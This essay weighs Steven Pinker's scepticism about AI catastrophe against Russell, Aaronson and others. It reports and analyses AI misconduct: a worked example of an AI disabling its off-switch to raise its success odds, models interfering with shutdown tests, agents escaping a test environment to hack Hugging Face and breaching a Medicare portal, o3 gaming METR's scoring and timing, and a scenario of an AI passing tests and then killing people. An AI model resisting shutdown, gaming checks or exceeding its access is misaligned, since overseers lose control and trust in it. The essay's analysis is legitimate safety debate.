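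By 2022 Pinker admitted that large networks could do things he had intuitively thought they couldn't. But on whether each bigger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought the models lacked any model of the world. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles and legal briefs, except to show off the program. People now use its successors for all three. Alexander recalls that GPT-3 could not reliably count the trophies on a table if you put down two and then add one. GPT-4 could do this. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and Alexander now thinks Pinker is just being stubborn.

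In 2022 Aaronson suggested things to look for by the end of the decade, including whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Aaronson described in a blog post called "The Mathocalypse". The conjecture had been a central open problem in theoretical computer science. It implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. In a comment on the 2022 debate, Aaronson had given "prove the Riemann hypothesis" as an example of a narrow goal for a future AI. A proof, found with the help of AI, came in November 2026.

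So Pinker was wrong to doubt that the models would get over their blunders. The proofs also weaken his argument about speed, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length too, and a machine that finds a long new one can't be searching blindly. The proofs don't affect his point about experiments, which applies least to mathematics. He had also hedged in 2022, saying that even a GPT that made no blunders would not show that AI was approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". But if no achievement could count as evidence of general intelligence, the lack of such evidence is not much reassurance.

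### Whether AI would need people's help

In 2019 Pinker wrote that without human cooperation, an AI that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". Seizing control of the world, unlike proving a theorem, would take a lot of raw materials. To improve itself, the AI would need faster processors, and people would have to build them, along with the power supply and any robots. It also couldn't foresee everything. Pinker accuses people who propose doom scenarios of confusing AI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and calculates the whole future from them.

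In the 2020 debate, Russell argued that engineers can't test a superintelligent system properly, because they would have to simulate the entire world and every way the system might use it. Pinker replied that if the world is too complicated for people to predict what the AI will do, it is also too complicated for the AI to predict what people will do. Russell agreed that forecasting someone's life in detail a century ahead is "complete nonsense", but he didn't think this ruled out an AI with great power over the world. That seems right, because an AI would only have to plan better than the people who opposed it, and it could do that without predicting every detail.

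In his 2018 review, Aaronson imagined a mammoth making Pinker's argument. The mammoth reasons that the new hairless apes may be smarter than it is, but that intelligence is only one advantage among many, and it is much bigger. The mammoth would have been right for a long time, because even intelligent animals need time to develop weapons such as spears. Aaronson estimates that humans took between 10,000 and a million years to become a catastrophe for other animals, depending on when you start counting.

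The mammoth example shows that a clever newcomer can be dangerous even if it starts out physically weak. But unlike the mammoths, who had no part in making the spears, people make the chips and generate the electricity that AI runs on, and they can discuss the danger and act on it. Robbins reports that Pinker still saw this dependence as a safeguard in 2026, while Alexander expects people to hand power to the machines. The safeguard would also end once AI could maintain itself. In the passage of "AI 2027" that Pinker quotes, the AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it releases its biological weapons. How far people would let an AI get would depend on how useful they found it and whether they saw reason to distrust it.

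### Whether a clever machine would want power

Pinker sees no reason to expect a clever machine to turn against people. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in 2019. He argues that humans evolved both reasoning and goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competition, and that engineers can build the reasoning without those goals.

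Russell agrees that intelligence and goals are separate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Pinker considers the term a fancy name for something David Hume said in the 18th century. But the idea is less reassuring than Pinker suggests, because it implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness any more than it brings a lust for power.

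Russell thinks an AI could seek power without any lust for it. In a 2019 reply to Pinker's remark about "alpha-male psychology", he wrote that a machine will pursue self-preservation and resources as "subgoals of any objective we do build in". AI researchers call these instrumental subgoals, because an agent pursues them only to help with its other goals. In the 2020 debate, Russell credited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with putting the argument clearly.

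Suppose an AI's only goal is to finish a job. It has a 90% chance of succeeding if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it can disable the switch without otherwise reducing its chance of success, that chance rises to 90%. A system that picks the plan most likely to finish the job will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Extra money or computing power could also raise its chances.

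This assumes that the system foresees that people might switch it off, has a way to stop them, and doesn't lose more by resisting than it gains. If its goal treats disabling the switch as a failure, resisting no longer gives it an advantage. Russell doesn't think people can reliably write all such exceptions into a goal, which leads to the separate dispute about badly chosen goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

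An AI also wouldn't have to bear people ill will to harm them. Aaronson pointed out in 2022 that humans have driven at least 900 animal species to extinction, and that only a minority of cases involved a wish to dominate them. More often the animals were in the way, or people didn't care enough to protect them.

Pinker called the argument about self-preservation fallacious in the 2020 debate. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony instead of itself. The iPhone shows that a complex machine need not protect itself, but it doesn't make plans and can't detect the toilet, so Russell's argument doesn't apply to it. The bee is a better example because its behaviour serves a goal. But if survival is only a means to an end, you would expect an agent to give up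 its life whenever that served the end better, as the bee does. Pinker's examples refute the argument as he stated it, that every intelligent system must protect itself at all costs, but not the claim that a capable planner will usually protect itself if it can.

Pinker's better point was that engineers could build a phone that whined and refused orders as its battery ran down, but nobody would buy it. Companies have the same reason to train AI systems to accept being switched off, and Russell's argument is only about what would help a system reach its goal, not what habits that training will produce. But customers also want AI that can carry out long projects without supervision, and a system that does this well has to plan around obstacles. Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-directed way. Russell was less pessimistic than Pinker's picture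 of the doomers might suggest. He said in 2020 that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and would then restrict the technology if they couldn't make it safe.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it harder to argue that AI will never reason well enough to plan as Russell describes. They are not evidence that it would seek power, because a system can prove a hard theorem without ever having an opportunity or a reason to resist shutdown. You have to look at how AI behaves to find out whether it seeks power.

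Pinker wrote in 2019 that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". In tests in 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, though others complied. *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology* (Page, 2026) describes an incident outside these shutdown tests, in which OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into another company's computers is much less serious than taking over a lab, and an agent might do it for a limited purpose. But Russell's argument is about such agents, which gain access or avoid shutdown because doing so helps them achieve something else.

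## Would people build an AI with a disastrous goal, and do warnings help?

In the best-known story about a badly chosen goal, someone tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. In another, which Pinker found in Russell's book, an AI told to cure cancer gives people tumours so that it can experiment on them. In a third, an AI told to make everyone happy puts them all on a dopamine drip. Pinker said in the Future of Life Institute debate with Russell that he first took some of these examples for spoofs.

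In 2019 Pinker called such scenarios "self-refuting". He argued that they assume people smart enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also assume that an AI able to rewire brains wouldn't understand what people meant. He considers balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence, so he thinks a machine that couldn't do these things would be too stupid to take over anything.

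"Self-refuting" is too strong for the half of Pinker's argument about designers. Clever people often do foolish things, so he can only say that this particular mistake is unlikely. He does allege a contradiction in the half about the machine, but that half is weaker.

### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Aaronson pointed out in 2018 that this argument conflicts with Pinker's own separation of intelligence from goals. If being smart is different from wanting something, an AI could be smart enough to know what people meant and still not want to do it. People have often used great intelligence to pursue goals that others consider base or bizarre.

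Rob Bensinger, who later co-wrote *The Problem*, made the same point in a 2013 LessWrong post titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that a superintelligence would understand human wishes very well, but its programmers would have to make it act on that understanding, and they would have to do so while the system was still too simple to understand much. If they gave it some other goal, it would not change that goal just because it later worked out what they had wanted.

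Pinker himself shows that a mind can know what a process shaped it to do and prefer something else. He understands better than most that natural selection favours people who reproduce. Yet in *How the Mind Works* (1997), he wrote that he had chosen not to have children, and that if his genes didn't like it they could "go jump in the lake". The comparison with AI is imperfect because natural selection, unlike an AI's developers, has no wishes.

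The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an objection much like Pinker's. He thought no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell answered in 2019 that the program might understand this, but the problems wouldn't affect its choices if avoiding them wasn't part of its goal.

Still, Pinker was right to object to the literal-minded AI in the paperclip story. Today's language models seldom take requests that literally. If you ask one how to stop a baby crying, it suggests feeding or rocking the baby, even though you didn't rule out harmful methods. Models learn from a huge amount of human writing, and companies then train them on people's judgements of their answers, so they pick up much of what a request leaves unsaid, and nobody has to list every exception. This makes it less likely that an AI would flood a town because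 its instructions didn't mention drowning. It also suggests that training can give a system both the ability to work out what people mean and the habit of doing it.

But the habit is unreliable. In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, described how OpenAI's model o3 cheated on programming tasks. When METR asked it to write a faster program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. It cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could often see how the scoring worked, but in fewer than 1% at a broader set. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour fitted what the user intended, and it answered no every time.

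This is a small, harmless version of what Bensinger described. The model could tell what people wanted but did something else that scored better. Pinker's argument needs the two abilities to occur together, and in o3 they sometimes didn't. But METR found the cheating fairly easily, and a model that games a test is far from one that turns people into raw materials.

### What gets left out of a goal

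Pinker also objects that no sensible engineer gives a machine a single goal. In the 2020 debate, he said that carmakers don't just design a car to go from A to B as fast as possible, but also put in brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring". The program that Uber uses to get you to the airport already balances several goals. However many goals you list, together they amount to a single ranking of possible futures, from best to worst. Russell worries that the ranking will omit something people care about. In the usual way of building AI, which he calls the "standard model", people specify a fixed objective and the system optimises it. He thinks this approach will fail in this way however long the list of goals becomes.

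Suppose a machine has ten units of resources to divide between factory output and clean air, and its score counts only output. It will put all ten units into output, because every unit put into clean air would lower its score. Suppose people need both, so that their benefit is the two amounts multiplied together. An even split would give them 5 × 5 = 25, but the machine's choice gives them 10 × 0 = 0.

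If you added clean air to the score, the machine would provide it. But if people also want quiet and nobody listed it, they will get output and clean air but no quiet. Russell said that a list of a thousand goals would probably still omit a million others. Nobody who lists human values includes the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

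The harm from leaving something out of the goal depends on how much the machine can change. If it could move only one unit from air to output, people would get 6 × 4 = 24 instead of 25 and would hardly notice. So a faulty goal that seems harmless in a weak system can be disastrous in a strong one.

The example assumes that the omitted good competes with output for the same resources. If the factory's workers couldn't work without clean air, the machine would keep some to maintain output. The example also assumes that nobody can correct the score. Pinker's catalytic converter shows why that matters. American carmakers fitted converters widely only from 1975, after decades of smog and a law that forced them to clean up exhaust. The engineers who designed the earlier cars were not idiots, but they had left out clean air, and people noticed and corrected the omission. Pinker can fairly call this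 a success, but it depended on the fact that cars can't resist being redesigned. A capable AI might resist a change to its goal if the change would make the original goal harder to achieve.

Russell's example was the fossil fuel industry. He borrowed the inventor Danny Hillis's idea that a corporation is like an algorithm that maximises profit and ignores everything else, and said that the industry had outwitted the rest of the human race. Pinker explained it more simply, saying that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. He is right that this requires no superhuman intelligence, but damage that nobody pays for is still an example of something a profit-maximising corporation ignores.

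Russell would rather build AI that is uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before using up the last of the clean air, because people might mind. He admits this could fail too. People's preferences change, and a machine might learn to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

### Testing and the culture of safety

Pinker bases his claim about the designers on how much safer engineering has made everyday life. In rich countries, death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. He credits governments and engineers, who studied accident statistics and introduced many rules, devices and design changes. He thinks people who predict an AI catastrophe write as if none of this had happened and engineers will suddenly hand control of the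 world to an untested machine.

Russell replied in 2019 that a safety culture works only because people point out how something could fail and then find ways to prevent it. A nuclear engineer who asks what would happen if molten sodium leaked into the water is doing their job. Russell thinks he is doing the same for AI, so it makes little sense to cite the safety culture as a reason for him to stop. Pinker accepted the principle in the debate and said that perhaps he had "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". But he thought the cancer and happiness stories were too far-fetched to count as ordinary safety engineering.

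Engineers made cars safer by counting crashes and learning from them. There were many crashes, and each left most people alive to learn from it. Nobody could learn from human extinction in this way. Engineers can learn from smaller AI failures, but only if these resemble the large ones and people act on what they learn.

Testing before release helps less than Pinker suggests. Russell gave the example of Intel's Pentium chip, which had an arithmetic fault that the company missed despite testing it on billions of sums. (Russell said the fault was in multiplication, but it was in division.) He said that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have found the fault. But verifying a powerful AI would require a specification of what counts as a good outcome for the world, and nobody has one. A product may also behave well during tests and badly afterward.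 Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. People designed that deception, but in "AI 2027" the AI itself behaves well until it no longer needs to.

Russell recalled an online exchange with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who said you would have to be extremely stupid to deploy a powerful system worldwide with an incorrect objective. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximising clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, he said it was because it had been the incorrect objective.

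The story is a good answer to Pinker, because the people who chose that objective were highly skilled and the system reached billions of users. In the same story, the company noticed its mistake and changed course. Russell wrote in 2019 that such algorithms had had "disastrous consequences for democratic systems", but the exchange with LeCun doesn't show that.

He also cited Chernobyl and Fukushima. Soviet corruption and cut corners could explain Chernobyl, but Japan's nuclear industry was sophisticated and cared about safety, and it failed too. More recently, an OpenAI agent breached an online portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. These cases show that advanced societies sometimes let dangerous systems fail, but not that the failures are likely to be total, and humanity survived all of them. Aaronson adds that people also build dangerous things on purpose. They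 built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time, and AI would be harder to contain because anyone can copy code.

In 2020 Russell was fairly hopeful, partly because he expected people to restrict the technology if they couldn't make it safe. By October 2025 he was campaigning for such restrictions. That month he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He described this as merely a request for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves see a significant chance of extinction.

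### What warnings cost

Pinker argues in his 2018 newspaper essay that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic, so warning about even a low risk can lead to worse than some unnecessary precautions. Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

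Something similar may have happened with AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email made public in Musk's later lawsuit, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men had warned publicly that AI might be extremely dangerous, and they responded by helping to found OpenAI that year. The warnings may therefore have helped to start a profitable industry, and if the danger is real, that may be the worst thing they have done.

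Pinker considers fatalism the greatest danger. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the people who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". But the survey doesn't show that warnings caused this attitude. These people may already have been withdrawn or pessimistic, and many people who look after their families also vote and campaign. The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter responded to their worries by asking the government to act.

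Both sides use nuclear power as an example of lost benefits. Pinker says vivid accidents frightened people away from a technology that could have done a great deal to limit climate change. He points out that Three Mile Island killed nobody and that the deaths at Fukushima came from the botched evacuation, not the nuclear accident. Russell agrees that the world lost something valuable, but he blames the industry for paying too little attention to its risks. In the two decades after 1990, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl.

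They can both be right, because the public may have overreacted to accidents that the industry should have prevented. For AI, though, the example supports early warnings from engineers, because a warning that leads to a safer reactor harms the industry much less than a meltdown does. It supports Pinker where a warning is so lurid that people reject the technology before engineers can fix it.

He also thinks people have a "worry budget", and that clever people would do more good by spending their time on climate change, nuclear war or pandemics than on AI doom. In remarks reprinted by Marginal Revolution, he complains that parts of effective altruism went from preventing malaria to planning a galaxy full of uploaded minds. Others say that worrying about doom distracts from the harms of AI itself. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says that AI is already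 doing harm and that constant doomsday talk has made matters worse. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) blames the AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" for worsening mundane dangers such as the Medicare breach.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

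So doom headlines don't seem to make people worry less about other AI risks, at least right after reading them. The experiments don't show whether years of such headlines would have a different effect. They also measured what people said they worried about, whereas Pinker and Korman are mostly concerned with how researchers and companies spend their time. An engineer who spends a year studying superintelligence can't spend the same year securing a health insurance portal, even if voters worry about both. But some work, such as keeping an agent out of systems it has no permission to enter, would serve both purposes.

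Pinker objects to multiplying a tiny chance of extinction by a huge number of future lives. If extinction would prevent 10 quadrillion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would mean ten million lives lost on average, and eliminating that chance would seem to justify almost any expense. Pinker says this reasoning applies to any danger that isn't logically impossible, including the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils" that nibble everyone to death.

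Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed billions of killer gerbils, you would want to ask whether that was a good idea. He is partly right, because heavy spending on AI means that its risks deserve more attention than those of an animal nobody is breeding. But his gerbils are killers by definition, and he and Pinker disagree about whether AI would kill people. Pinker's objection works against anyone who relies on a tiny probability of extinction and a vast future. It doesn't work against Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at one in five or more. At those odds, the danger to the eight billion people alive now is enough reason to worry.

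### AI safety and AI doom

At the end of the 2020 debate, Pinker said he agreed with most of what Russell thought about AI, but that the word "existential" didn't help with ordinary concerns about safety. He has kept to that position. In his open letter of September 2026, he granted that the dangers of AI are real but warned that "doomerism may be counterproductive", and in November he again distinguished AI safety from AI doom. According to Robbins, Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for the harm they do.

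Alexander does not accept the division. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he uses "AI safety" for work that includes preventing extinction. Robbins reports that he wants limits on computing power and sees two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and one with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

Pinker and Alexander could support many of the same rules. A law that made companies test their models, report incidents and pay for damage would reduce the harm from a hacked portal, and might also expose early signs of something worse. Liability works less well against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. They would be most likely to disagree about a very powerful model that had passed every test. Pinker's view of engineering implies that passing would be a good reason to release it. Alexander helped write a scenario in which the AI passes the tests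 and then kills nearly everyone, so he would want to know why the model had passed.
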